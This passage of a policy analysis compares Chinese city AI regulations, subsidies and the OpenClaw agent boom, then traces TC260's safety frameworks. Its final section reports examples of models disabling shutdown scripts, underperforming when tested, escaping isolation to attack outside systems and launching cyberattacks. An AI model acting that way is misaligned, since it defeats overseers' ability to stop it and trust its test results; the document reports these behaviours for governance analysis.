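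Shanghai followed on 20 October with the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市推动人工智能大模型创新发展若干措施（2023‑2025年）* (2023), a set of measures on large models. The measures cite the 2022 regulation as one of their foundations and offer special rewards for major results. Five bodies issued this growth plan, including the cyberspace office of the city's Party committee, which is part of the censorship system that checks chatbots before launch. Guangdong, the province that contains Shenzhen, published 22 measures on 13 November. InvestHK's *Guangdong issued “22 Implementation Opinions” on development of the General Artificial Intelligence* reports that they include a national hub for computing power.

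*The State of AI Safety in China* also lists the provinces of Zhejiang and Fujian, which have policies on AI development, and Anhui, which has one on artificial general intelligence. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong lead the three economic regions where more than 80% of China's AI development takes place. The local policies mostly promote AI, but Concordia AI identified seven kinds of safety-related measure in them, from alignment (making a model's behaviour fit human intentions and values) to watermarking.

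The table compares the two city regulations and Beijing's measures under those seven headings, using the Beijing Municipal Government's (2023) English version of the Beijing measures. It omits the provincial policies of Guangdong, Zhejiang, Anhui and Fujian, so it shows how firmly three leading cities worded their measures but not how widely each measure spread.

| Measure | Shenzhen regulation, 2022 | Shanghai regulation, 2022 | Beijing measures, 2023 |
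|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | None | None | None |
| Early warning | "Ex-ante assessment and risk warning" for high-risk applications | Ethics experts assess potential risks to life, health and public safety | None |
| International cooperation | Encourages research exchanges and work with standards bodies | Uses conferences as a platform for work on AI development and governance | None |
| Pre-deployment supervision | Assessment for high-risk applications, disclosure for the rest | Compliance review for listed high-risk products, disclosure for the rest | Helps companies by "ensuring the seamless progression of security assessment" |
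| Ethics | Committee drafts norms and supervises companies | Experts draft guidelines and advise | Public service platforms and training |
| Testing | City promotes testing platforms; companies must assess risks | Companies "shall be encouraged to submit evaluation reports" | City plans open platforms for evaluating large models |
| Watermarking and provenance | None | None | None |

The quoted passages differ a good deal in strength. Shenzhen's is a rule, although an unfinished one. Shanghai's leaves the decision to the company. The city of Beijing promises to help companies through the central government's security assessment and algorithm filing, but adds no check of its own. This help would probably be useful to a start-up with no compliance staff, which might run better tests as a result, but the city classes it as a service to business, while Concordia AI lists it under supervision.

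Some of the empty cells are uncertain. Beijing's English version paraphrases the Chinese, and its last item, on "principles and codes of conduct in scientific activities", is probably about science and technology ethics. The paraphrase could also have omitted a short phrase on alignment, and Concordia AI did find local policies that promote model alignment. The gap on watermarking matters less because national rules now require labels on AI-generated content.

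Shanghai has focused most on international cooperation. Its AI regulation names the World AI Conference as a channel for such cooperation, and the city is now also home to WAICO, the organization founded at the 2026 conference.

### Where the money goes

The policies issued since 2023 bind companies much less than the two regulations do. They instruct local offices and set targets, and the later ones also have budgets. In July 2025 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization announced vouchers worth RMB 1 billion in total, about US$140 million at the time. The other two policies in the table were 2025 drafts for public comment, so their final terms may differ. One covers Zhongguancun Science City, in Beijing's main technology district, and the other covers Beijing's sub-centre, on the city's eastern side.

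| Policy | Computing power | Models and research | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, July 2025 | RMB 600m in vouchers; up to 30% of rental costs, or up to 100% for a year with a preference for small, young companies | RMB 300m in vouchers; up to 50% of a contract to use another company's model, at most RMB 5m | RMB 100m in vouchers; up to 30% of a contract, at most RMB 5m |
| Zhongguancun Science City, draft, February 2025 | Up to RMB 300m a year; up to 50% of the cost of domestic computing power, normally at most RMB 20m a year | Up to RMB 300m a year for research; at most RMB 30m for a project | Up to RMB 50m a year; up to 30% of a sale, at most RMB 3m |
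| Beijing sub-centre, draft, October 2025 | Up to 30% of a contract, at most RMB 500,000 per company a year | Up to RMB 1m for a company that registers a generative AI service | 10% of purchases, at most RMB 1m per company a year |

None of these sums is earmarked for safety testing, and they are large compared with the penalties in the national AI rules. A company in Shanghai can receive RMB 5 million towards its training data, which is 25 times the maximum fine under the rules on emotional companion services. A subsidy and a fine are not directly comparable, and regulators can also suspend a service, but a company's dealings with its city government will mostly be about support.

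The sub-centre's registration bonus mixes the two aims. It pays a company up to RMB 1 million for registering a generative AI service with the CAC, provided the service also does well in practical use. This rewards compliance, since an unregistered chatbot gets no bonus. But it also treats a completed safety assessment as a measure of economic success, as Shanghai does. In its review of 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission listed 137 registered large models among the city's achievements. If the city counts as the CAC does, that is nearly a fifth of the national total at the end of that year. Local CAC offices therefore check services in places whose governments want more registrations, although the central CAC makes the final decision, which limits how far that can lower the standard.

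Shanghai has also set targets for computing power. Its December 2024 plan aimed for more than 100 exaflops by the end of 2025, according to Global Times' *Shanghai plans to build world-class AI industry ecosystem by end of 2025* (2024). One exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Three months later, Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市关于促进智算云产业创新发展的实施意见（2025-2027年）* (2025), a plan for AI cloud computing, set a goal of 200 exaflops by 2027, with over 70% of it "independent and controllable", which here plainly refers to the supply of chips and systems. The plan also sets a target of RMB 200 billion for the size of the AI cloud industry.

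Beijing has raised its target even faster. In 2023 the city wanted its core AI industry to reach RMB 300 billion by 2025 (Jin, 2023, *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector*). Its nine-part action plan, released on 5 January 2026, aims for more than RMB 1 trillion within two years, according to Wang (2026) of China City News. Officials can change what counts as a "core industry", so the two targets may not be strictly comparable. Even so, city officials whose superiors expect growth on that scale have a strong reason not to delay AI products.

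Local governments also offer support that doesn't appear in these budgets. Both 2022 regulations open public data to AI developers, and the Shanghai regulation promises smaller companies fair access to it. Shenzhen's regulation also provides legal support for subsidies. For example, the Qianhai Authority, which covers a cooperation zone between Shenzhen and Hong Kong, cites it as a basis for measures to attract AI companies.

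### Safety labs, test platforms and sandboxes

Shanghai's government established an AI safety and governance lab in July 2024, and Beijing's did the same in September, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI compared the labs to other countries' national AI safety institutes. China had no national institute of its own at the time. Concordia AI's review of the year noted that there had been no news of activity by the Shanghai lab since its launch. The launch alone is weak evidence that the city was testing anything, though half a year is a short time for a new lab.

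Test platforms are a more common local project. Beijing's 2023 measures call for benchmarks, evaluation tools and an open service that assesses large models automatically. The Zhongguancun draft also supports national-level platforms for evaluating models and for safety and ethics, in the same article as platforms for testing AI chips and checking that hardware and software work together. Such platforms can measure how well a model writes code or how readily it would help someone poison people. Beijing's measures mention several "dimensions" of evaluation but name no dangerous capabilities, so the benchmark designers will decide whether to test for them.

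Cities also let companies try products under lighter rules. In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a product under supervision while officials relax or adapt the normal requirements. Shanghai's regulation directs officials to "explore" sandboxes and allows trials of driverless vehicles, AI medical devices and drones in Pudong, its main development zone. Beijing's measures plan pilots of "inclusive and prudent" supervision in parts of Zhongguancun. Shenzhen's Article 44 is similar, but it is the only one of the three general provisions that states which products qualify. None of the three requires companies to report what went wrong in a trial, although that would be the most useful thing for a regulator to learn.

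### Agents and open source

Local governments began subsidising the development of AI agents months before the OpenClaw warnings and the national policy that followed. Shanghai's data vouchers of July 2025 and those in the sub-centre's draft of October 2025 both cover companies that develop agents. The draft would also give up to RMB 500,000 to a company that leads work on an international standard, and its priorities include protocols for multi-agent systems. Such protocols could help with safety if they let people trace which agent did what, but the draft's stated goal is Chinese intellectual property in key fields.

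Support for open source is older and broader. Both 2022 regulations back open-source platforms and communities, Beijing promised "extensive support" for an open-source ecosystem in its 2023 measures, and Shanghai adopted a separate open-source plan in 2025. Open source here covers code, tools and data sets as well as open-weight models. Neither regulation has a separate rule for models whose weights anyone can download, even though no city could recall such a model once a company has published it.

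Beijing has a plan on AI for scientific research that runs from 2025 to 2027. Science and Technology Daily's *Beijing Releases Policy for AI-powered Research* (2025) calls it China's first local policy dedicated to the subject and reports that it aims for an open-source ecosystem. Scientific AI includes the bioengineering models that Concordia AI counts as frontier systems, and a laboratory that uses one only internally does not have to register it with the CAC. The conditions a city attaches to its research grants could therefore matter more for such models than its rules for chatbots.

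## Do local measures shape national policy?

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* predicted in 2024 that frontier safety measures in the provinces "could inform and foreshadow future national actions", because China often tries policies locally first. In 2021, while Shenzhen's AI regulation was still a draft, China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* had already suggested that the city might end up setting standards for the rest of the country.

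The prediction that local measures could foreshadow national ones is hard to refute, but the record since 2022 offers a reasonable test. The local text should be older, and ideally some document should connect it to the national one. A similar clause in a later national rule is not enough, since officials in Beijing and Shenzhen read the same foreign laws, worry about the same products, and could have written similar clauses independently.

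### How China tries out a policy

A central ministry normally starts a policy experiment by publishing guidelines and choosing the provinces that will take part. The provinces pick cities or counties, which publish their own plans. If the ministry likes the results, it may add more sites, promote a few of them as models and eventually issue a national policy. Officials rarely cancel a failed trial and usually just stop expanding it. Local officials have room to devise their own measures, but the centre decides which to keep, a system the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls "experimentation under hierarchy".

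Carbon trading became national policy in 2021 after a single round of trials, which began in 2011 in seven places, including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. A reform of county finances was tried in 1,246 counties over more than ten rounds but never became national policy.

Both examples come from *Policy Experimentation in China* (Wang and Yang, 2021), which identified 633 centrally backed experiments in nearly 20,000 government documents from 1980 to 2020. Of the experiments, 53.9% became national policy. The data exclude local initiatives that no central ministry endorsed, which are presumably less likely to become national policy.

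Wang and Yang also tested how much Beijing could learn from the trials. In 80.7% of the experiments, the trial sites had higher income per person than places that did not take part. Politics explained nearly half of this bias, since local leaders with good promotion prospects were keener to take part and ministers' patronage ties affected which sites they chose. Local governments also spent almost 5% more on the policy area during a trial, but the extra spending stopped once the policy went national. The central government did not fully correct for any of this. Trials were more likely to go national if their sites received a windfall from land sales, even though such windfalls are unrelated to a policy's quality. The three main findings also appear in the journal version, Wang and Yang (2025).

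These results matter for AI because Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing are the kind of rich, ambitious places that ministries tend to choose. A risk review that works in Shenzhen is supported by specialist companies and well-funded officials, which a poor inland city may lack. Reports of local success are therefore weak evidence that a measure would work across China, and even national adoption mostly shows that the central government approved of the local results.

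Scholars disagree about where policy experiments begin. As *Policy experimentation under pressure in contemporary China* explains, some reserve the term "experiment" for trials that higher levels of government initiate, while others think the centre mainly selects from what local governments have already tried. *Bottom Up Institutional Change and Growth in China* supports the second view, crediting farmers, entrepreneurs and junior officials with many reforms usually attributed to central design.

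The top-down account fits recent policy better. *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* (Tsai and Lin, 2022) describes a sequence under Xi Jinping in which the centre publishes a document first, local governments adapt it and report back, and the centre then revises its rules. After the State Council issued guidance on start-ups in 2015, for example, Fujian used the policy to attract young Taiwanese and Guangdong used it to attract technology companies, each following the role Beijing had given it. A local measure that looks like an early draft of national policy may therefore be an adaptation of a central plan.

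### Four measures through time

| Measure | Local text | National text | Documented link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered risk supervision | Shenzhen and Shanghai, 2022 | Recommendation rules, March 2022; generative AI measures, 2023 | None known |
| Ethics committees | Shenzhen and Shanghai, 2022 | General science ethics reviews, 2023; AI ethics measures, 2026 | None known |
| Testing before release | Shanghai, 2022 (voluntary) | Security assessment provisions, 2018; generative AI measures, 2023 | None to the cities; the April 2023 draft of the measures named the 2018 provisions |
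| Sandboxes and trials | Shenzhen and Shanghai, 2022 | No general AI rule | A central plan of 2020 told Shenzhen to go first |

National and local officials were most likely working on similar ideas for tiered supervision at the same time. Both cities adopted it before the national measures on generative AI, which also call for supervision by category and grade. But the CAC's recommendation rules, which took effect about six months before either city passed its regulation, had already ordered a graded system for algorithms. Shenzhen has a slightly stronger claim to have come first if drafts count, because it sent its draft to the local congress in June 2021, with a risk management system that emphasised trial and use. The national details are still unfinished. In April 2026, TC260 listed the classification and grading of AI applications among its priorities for the year, as AI Safety in China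 reports.

Shenzhen has one ethics committee for the whole city, whereas the national measures require one inside each organisation, so the two have little in common beyond the name. If Beijing had copied Shenzhen, it would more likely have created public committees with authority over companies. The ethics review pilot also began in May 2026, a month after the national measures took effect. Tsai and Lin describe the same order, in which the trial follows the rule.

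The compulsory national assessment before release seems to have extended a system the CAC already had, rather than a local one. The April 2023 draft of the national measures named the CAC's 2018 assessment provisions for forums and chat rooms, although the final text refers only to "relevant state provisions". Shanghai's voluntary testing scheme came shortly before the national assessment and may also have influenced it, but the CAC can't have learned much from a voluntary scheme less than a year old.

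Sandboxes are the best candidate for a real policy experiment, because Shenzhen had central authorisation for its trials of low-risk products. So far, the binding national rules on AI contain no general permission for such trials. Wang and Yang note that promising local innovations typically reach the central government within a year or two, but Shenzhen's regulation is now four years old. Ministries may still be collecting results, or the idea may have stalled without an announcement.

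Watermarking, also on Concordia AI's list of local safety measures, is a clearer case of national policy coming first. The national rules on synthetic media required labels from January 2023, four months before the city of Beijing released the first of the local policies on general-purpose AI.

None of the four histories confirms the prediction. Local measures may still have had less visible influence, since Chinese ministries usually cite higher laws as the basis for a measure and have no reason to credit a city. Officials may also have passed on lessons in meetings that left no public record. But someone who read only national documents would have anticipated the main duties at least as well as someone who studied Shenzhen and Shanghai.

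### How local offices carry out national registration

National policy shapes local work in the registration of generative AI services. Provincial cyberspace offices check applications against a national standard, and the central CAC makes the decision.

The public register can hide this division of labour. Every entry in *The State of AI Safety in China*'s extract from the March 2024 register gives a location, which also begins the registration number. The number for Baidu's ERNIE Bot, for instance, starts with "Beijing". This only shows which local office handled a national procedure, but a foreign reader might think the city issued a permit under its own rules.

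Local regulators have more responsibility for applications built on already registered models, which made up nearly two in five entries by the end of April 2026. Provinces could differ in how quickly and strictly they handle these applications, even though the national rules are the same. Local regulators could also influence those rules by telling the CAC what they learn from handling hundreds of cases, such as which tests companies find easy to game. No published document shows this happening, but it is a more plausible way for provinces to influence safety testing than a vague article in a city regulation.

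The same provinces want to attract AI companies, and officials' careers can depend on looking innovative. Tsai and Lin cite research by Ma Liang, who found that new local leaders drop their predecessors' innovations because starting new ones does more for their own careers. A city may therefore abandon an AI policy even if Beijing did not disapprove of it.

### The OpenClaw case

In early 2026, local governments promoted the agent software OpenClaw while national agencies warned about it. The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger had released the open-source program in November 2025, and Chinese users nicknamed it "the lobster". MIIT's vulnerability database issued its first warning about the software on 5 February.

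A month later, on 7 March, the Longgang district of Shenzhen published ten draft measures to support OpenClaw and "one-person companies", start-ups in which a single founder uses AI in place of staff. Wuxi's high-tech zone followed with a similar draft on 9 March, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cities race to build AI agent hubs around OpenClaw* (2026). On 10 March Longhua, another Shenzhen district, proposed up to RMB 20 million for key projects with AI agents, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026). Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six districts with draft OpenClaw subsidies within a week, including districts in Hefei, Hangzhou and Nanjing.

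The national emergency team published its warning in mid-March, and the Ministry of State Security followed about a week later. By then, local governments had offered subsidies and were already helping people use OpenClaw. On 14 March, Longgang hosted an OpenClaw conference where engineers from the start-up Moonshot AI installed the software for free, according to KrASIA's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*. The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* reports that a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission had run a training session for thousands of people.

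It is less certain whether any district had paid out money. The proposals were drafts, and Longgang's was open for comment until 6 April. Longgang District government's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026), the Chinese text of the draft, leaves the start date blank. It would cover up to 40% of a company's spending on buying or building an OpenClaw system, up to RMB 2 million a year. The district's largest offer, RMB 10 million, is an equity investment in the draft, so the district would receive a stake in the company. Fortune (2026) described this offer as a grant.

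Longgang's draft attaches no security conditions to these subsidies. It would give companies public data with personal details removed, but has no provision on malicious plug-ins, data leaks or agents that misunderstand their users. The Wuxi government (2026) aimed its money more at industry and offered up to RMB 5 million, with the largest amounts for advances such as intelligent robots and automated inspection.

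Local governments took different approaches to OpenClaw. Cheng found no OpenClaw-specific incentives from the Beijing and Shanghai city governments, although Caixin Global reports that Shanghai promoted the software through a developer contest. The Beijing AI Safety Institute, apparently the lab that the city founded in 2024, produced a tool for auditing OpenClaw's security. Some officials also wanted to use the software themselves. Shenzhen Government Online describes a "Government Lobster" running on a government network, while China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* mentions reports that authorities had warned state bodies against installing OpenClaw on work devices.

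China Policy judged that the central authorities were tacitly allowing local experimentation. That may be right, but this was not an experiment in Heilmann's sense, because no ministry is known to have chosen the districts, set them a question or arranged to compare their results. Longgang cited a Shenzhen city plan and the State Council's "AI+" initiative, which encourages the use of AI across the economy. Its officials could claim to be following Beijing even while another part of the central government was warning people about the product they were promoting. The districts were also competing with each other. Cheng thinks they have begun to measure success by the number of agents running in their territory and the computing power they use.

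The national response did not follow the districts' lead. TC260 consulted on Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026) from 31 March to 15 April, overlapping for about a week with the public consultation on Longgang's subsidies. The national policy on agents followed in May and raised a concern about "operational loss of control" that could not have been predicted from Longgang's March draft alone.

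### What a local document reveals about Beijing's intentions

Longgang's draft is good evidence of what district officials thought their superiors would reward. They believed, with reason, that Beijing wanted companies to adopt AI quickly. The draft provides almost no evidence of how much risk from agents the central government would accept. Beijing's failure to stop the subsidies is also hard to interpret, because central officials may have approved, disagreed among themselves or thought a district's draft too minor to intervene in.

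Local safety clauses also call for caution as evidence of national plans. Shenzhen's lawmakers were willing to put risk tiers and advance assessment into a law on industrial promotion, and nobody in Beijing prevented it, but this doesn't show that national leaders planned to do the same. Even trials formally backed by a ministry have been adopted nationally only slightly more than half the time, so a local clause without such backing should be treated as considerably weaker evidence of future national policy.

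A local text deserves more weight if a central document names the place as a test site and says what the trial should find out. It deserves still more if a ministry publishes an evaluation or extends the trial to ordinary provinces without extra money. For frontier AI, the 2026 ethics review pilot offers better clues than any district's subsidy plan. If its participants start asking developers about deception or weapons, and the national standards then include those questions, that will be the first well-documented case of Concordia AI's prediction coming true.

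## How do Chinese authorities describe the risks of frontier AI?

In 2023, Chinese regulators' main worry about generative AI was what chatbots might tell the public. By September 2026, TC260 was writing that models had already refused to shut down, hidden their abilities from testers and broken into outside computer systems. The change is easiest to follow in the AI Safety Governance Frameworks, which TC260 has published during China's annual cybersecurity week every September since 2024.

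The frameworks guide companies but do not bind them. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use version 3.0 as a yardstick when supervising companies. He also thought customers would trust companies more for following it.

The frameworks are still the best single guide to the lead regulator's views. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drew up version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, with help from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. Research institutes and companies also took part.

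| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 9 September 2024 | 15 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Classes of risk | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | The same three, with new headings for agents and robots |
| Loss of control | An ethical risk for the future | A derivative risk and a governance principle | Present in all three classes and a governance principle |
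| Stated reasons for the text | China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of diplomatic proposals from 2023 | Reasoning models and small open models, which came sooner than expected | AI agents, automated cyberattacks and signs of self-improvement |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the model, its data or the hardware, such as bias or poisoned training data. Application risks arise when people use AI badly or maliciously, or when it fails in use. Derivative risks are the wider effects on jobs, resources, ethics and human control. Geopolitechs says version 1.0 has all three classes, but the text of that version has only the first two. The English contents page of version 3.0 uses "secondary" for the third class in one chapter and "derivative" in the next.

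### Loss of control

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists 26 risks, and loss of control is the last. According to the official English text, future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". Reuters translates the passage more tentatively, saying such a future "could not be ruled out", in an article The Straits Times published as *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. TC260 puts the scenario under ethics, together with discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. Its first countermeasure for that group is to filter training data and verify outputs, which would do little to stop a system that was already copying itself.

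Version 2.0 kept the scenario and added that it might begin with sudden, unexpected "leaps" in AI's intelligence, after which AI could acquire resources, replicate and compete with people for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, also describes a new governance principle on trustworthy applications and preventing loss of control, and an addendum that calls for ultimate human control and value alignment. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai AI Lab, wrote on the CAC's website that the core aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Commentaries of this kind accompany most official releases and nearly always praise them. Even so, the CAC did not have to publish a reading of its framework that includes humanity's long-term survival.

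In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, foreign analysts Sheehan and Singer (2025) also found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

The larger change came in 2026, when TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* listed a form of loss of control among the ordinary defects of models. It is the fourth risk on the list, just after hallucinations, weak safeguards and injection attacks, and its heading translates as "behaviour deviates from expectations". To finish a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators or refuse a user's instructions. The frameworks group risks by type, so the position doesn't indicate severity, but it does mean that the drafters now treat loss of control as a technical fault in existing systems as well as a distant question of machine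 consciousness.

A box beside the entry gives three examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. In the third example, models trying to improve their test scores escaped from isolation and broke into real external systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example closely resembles the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The drafters conclude that such behaviour could make AI harder to control and interrupt, and safety test results harder to trust.

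Frontier safety researchers in the United States and Britain describe the same concerns in nearly the same terms. TC260 may also be relying on the same evidence, since in the box it cites industry reports and no tests of its own. The passage is therefore good evidence that Chinese drafters follow foreign incidents closely, but weaker evidence that Chinese testers have independently reached the same conclusions.

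Version 3.0 still names escape from human control as a possible derivative risk, and its principles call for AI to stay under human control at all times. In version 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. The equivalent sentence in version 3.0 adds risks to human survival and development.

### Weapons, cyberattacks and self-improving AI

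The frameworks have covered CBRN misuse from the start. Version 1.0 warned that AI could greatly reduce the knowledge non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It did not list radiological weapons. TC260 advised developers to keep sensitive data on the listed weapons out of training sets and to track how customers ultimately use their systems.

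A year later, in comments quoted by Jiang, the drafters explained in more detail that the broad datasets behind AI models may contain basic knowledge about such weapons, and that some systems also have tools for retrieving more. Extremists or terrorists could use both to learn how to make a weapon, which would undermine "existing control regimes". The English name for this risk in Jiang's article is "the loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of these weapons. Anyone who counts mentions of "loss of control" in Chinese policy documents could easily confuse it with the other scenario, in which people lose control of the AI itself.

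Version 3.0 covers all "American-style" catastrophic risks, according to a South Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026). That description is too broad to show whether the advice on weapons has become stronger or weaker. TC260 also added a general commitment to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks, but this does not yet require developers to do anything.

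The treatment of cyberattacks changed more. Version 1.0 described AI as a tool that human attackers could use to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords, write malicious code and send phishing emails. Version 3.0 has a separate heading for threats to cybersecurity and describes three. First, attackers can now generate complex attacks by giving AI instructions in ordinary language. Second, defences built on fixed rules and samples of known attacks may fail against AI that adapts. Third, TC260 says uneven AI development upsets the balance of cyber capabilities, presumably between countries as well as companies.

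The third part covers attacks that an AI agent starts on its own. An agent with a legitimate task may break the rules, form the intention to attack and carry the attack out, in the worst case causing a widespread incident without warning. TC260 says this can happen when an agent has network access and can run programs and alter files, while the constraints on its behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and the monitoring are all too weak. The passage links cyber risk to loss of control, which suggests that the government's concern extends beyond hackers.

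Self-improvement is the newest concern. The 2024 risk list mentions self-replication, but not a system that makes itself more capable. The 2025 reference to "leaps" came closer, but left their cause unexplained. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes, in the present tense, a self-accelerating trend in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It asks whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control, and says the matter deserves attention and vigilance.

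The preface also explains what prompted the update. Over the past year, models became better at planning long tasks, remembering long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, while agents became better at using tools and working across applications. Assistants and "agent phones" brought these abilities to ordinary users. TC260 sums this up as a move from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Jiang reports that version 2.0 was also a response to technical change, because reasoning models had raised AI's intellectual abilities "beyond expectation" and the release of efficient lightweight models had made AI much easier to deploy. Neither explanation gives foreign pressure or a summit declaration as the cause, though version 1.0 had a partly diplomatic purpose.

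### Risk grades, agent controls and sandboxes

The recommendations have become more practical with each version. The first framework advised companies to limit features that people might abuse, label outputs, disclose risks and check the security of their suppliers. Geopolitechs reports that Version 2.0 has more than 30 measures, arranged by stage of an AI system's life. They include kill switches, ways to restore an earlier version of a model, checks on outside tools and shared databases of risks.

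SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, notes that version 2.0 also introduced principles for grading risks. Version 3.0 develops these principles in its first appendix. Officials and companies are to grade an AI risk by where the system works, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it, and then choose measures to match the grade. OhmyNews reports that there are five grades and that detailed rules are planned for each industry.

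This method suits a hospital system or a popular chatbot better than an unreleased frontier model. An AI that helps run a power grid would probably receive a high grade because of its setting, even if its abilities were modest. A far more capable model that its developer used only for internal research would have high intelligence but little scale and no obviously dangerous setting. Whether such a model counts as high-risk will depend on how the three factors combine. If intelligence alone could put a system in the top grade, the method would be close to the capability thresholds that some American developers use.

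The second appendix of version 3.0 sets out a risk management framework for agents. According to OhmyNews, every agent should have a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and should get a person's approval before a high-risk operation. When operators retire an agent, they should withdraw its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares the framework to managing staff from hiring to departure, and notes that it builds on an existing Chinese standard for agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026.

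These controls are sensible, and they would limit the harm from an agent that misunderstands its task or follows a malicious web page. They are less certain to stop the behaviour in TC260's own examples, where models exploited flaws to get past their permissions. To contain such models, an operator needs effective isolation and monitoring that detects when it fails. The four risks that version 3.0 lists for agents (identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory) are therefore only part of the problem.

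The sandbox proposal concerns regulatory sandboxes, the supervised product trials that some cities already plan or allow. Chinese officials now also use "sandbox" to mean the isolated computing environment in which developers test a model. TC260 wants the regulatory trials to be flexible, dynamic and controllable, and to give companies room to make and correct mistakes. OhmyNews reports that the text includes entry criteria for each field and conditions under which participants are exempt from liability. For frontier safety, the most important condition would be a duty to report failures, which the city sandboxes in Shenzhen, Shanghai and Beijing lack.

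All this advice is part of a policy that promotes AI growth. The first framework includes the instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and the third still lists innovative development as the first priority, with risk prevention as the starting point and goal of governance. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen rejects a fixed balance between development and risk prevention and argues that the level of safety measures should depend on the specific risks that appear. His approach would allow strict controls on a dangerous model, but only after someone had identified the danger.

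Some entries in the frameworks have little to do with frontier AI. The first version, from 2024, already listed foreign export controls on chips and software as a supply chain risk. Version 3.0 does too, and OhmyNews treats this as its most striking clause. According to the same commentary, version 3.0 also mentions ideological security, cognitive warfare and cultural diversity, and its principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign negotiator could agree with TC260's pages on deception and shutdown and still object to much of the rest.

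### Statements by leaders and regulators

In July 2026, Xi Jinping, China's president and Party leader, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". He also said the authorities should pay close attention to AI's intrinsic and derivative risks, according to The Straits Times. Two months later, TC260 used almost the same sentence on human control in version 3.0.

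Xi's remark repeated ideas that Chinese officials had already expressed. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that AI should stay under human control at all times, as AI Safety in China reported, and "derivative" was already a risk class in version 2.0. Xi therefore seems to have taken his vocabulary from drafters and diplomats, and his use of it gives lower officials good reason to keep working on the subject. In 2024, by contrast, Concordia AI had found no apparent focus on frontier safety among the top leaders. But WAIC is an international showcase, where a Chinese leader has every reason to sound responsible, and Xi didn't define control or assign anyone to ensure it.

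The CAC official Wang Lihong was more specific, saying on 1 September 2026 that frontier models bypassing sandboxes, circumventing safety boundaries and attacking real production systems called for particular vigilance. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a longer version of the Reuters article, reports the statement and identifies Wang as a senior official at the regulator, but doesn't name the audience. The statement came two weeks before version 3.0 and describes the same events as TC260's box. It is stronger evidence of regulatory interest than a diplomat's speech would be, because Wang works at the agency that registers China's chatbots. The May policy on agents had already named "operational loss of control" as a risk.

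Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in a government outlet on 13 September that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security in all areas. His readers were presumably mostly Chinese officials. Chen fears that a foreign state or its companies will have a powerful cyber tool that China lacks, which could happen even if the model were perfectly obedient. His remarks fit TC260's line about an uneven balance of capabilities much better than its examples of models that disobey.

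The two concerns can lead to opposite policies. China, like everyone else, benefits when American companies slow down and test more if the danger is that a model escapes its developer, but it should catch up as fast as possible if the danger is American superiority. Scholars close to the security services' work sometimes hold both views. Li Yan, who heads research on technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank, warned in a 2025 interview about loss of control over self-learning systems and about strategic misjudgement between great powers. AI Safety in China notes that Li was also sharply critical of American policy in the interview.

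Chinese state media reacted with hostility in mid-September 2026 when American developers asked for a slower pace of AI development. CNA reports that China Daily called the proposals from Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and Global Times saw a "Cold War playbook". Global Times also argued that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI worldwide, which assumes that this risk exists. On 14 September, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" at a regular press briefing.

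A day later, answering press questions about the American warnings, Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control". He cited version 3.0, released the day before, as evidence that China was acting, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026). Both answers came shortly before Xi's expected visit to Washington and served Chinese diplomacy. They show that the government was willing to discuss loss of control but not to let American companies set the terms of the discussion.

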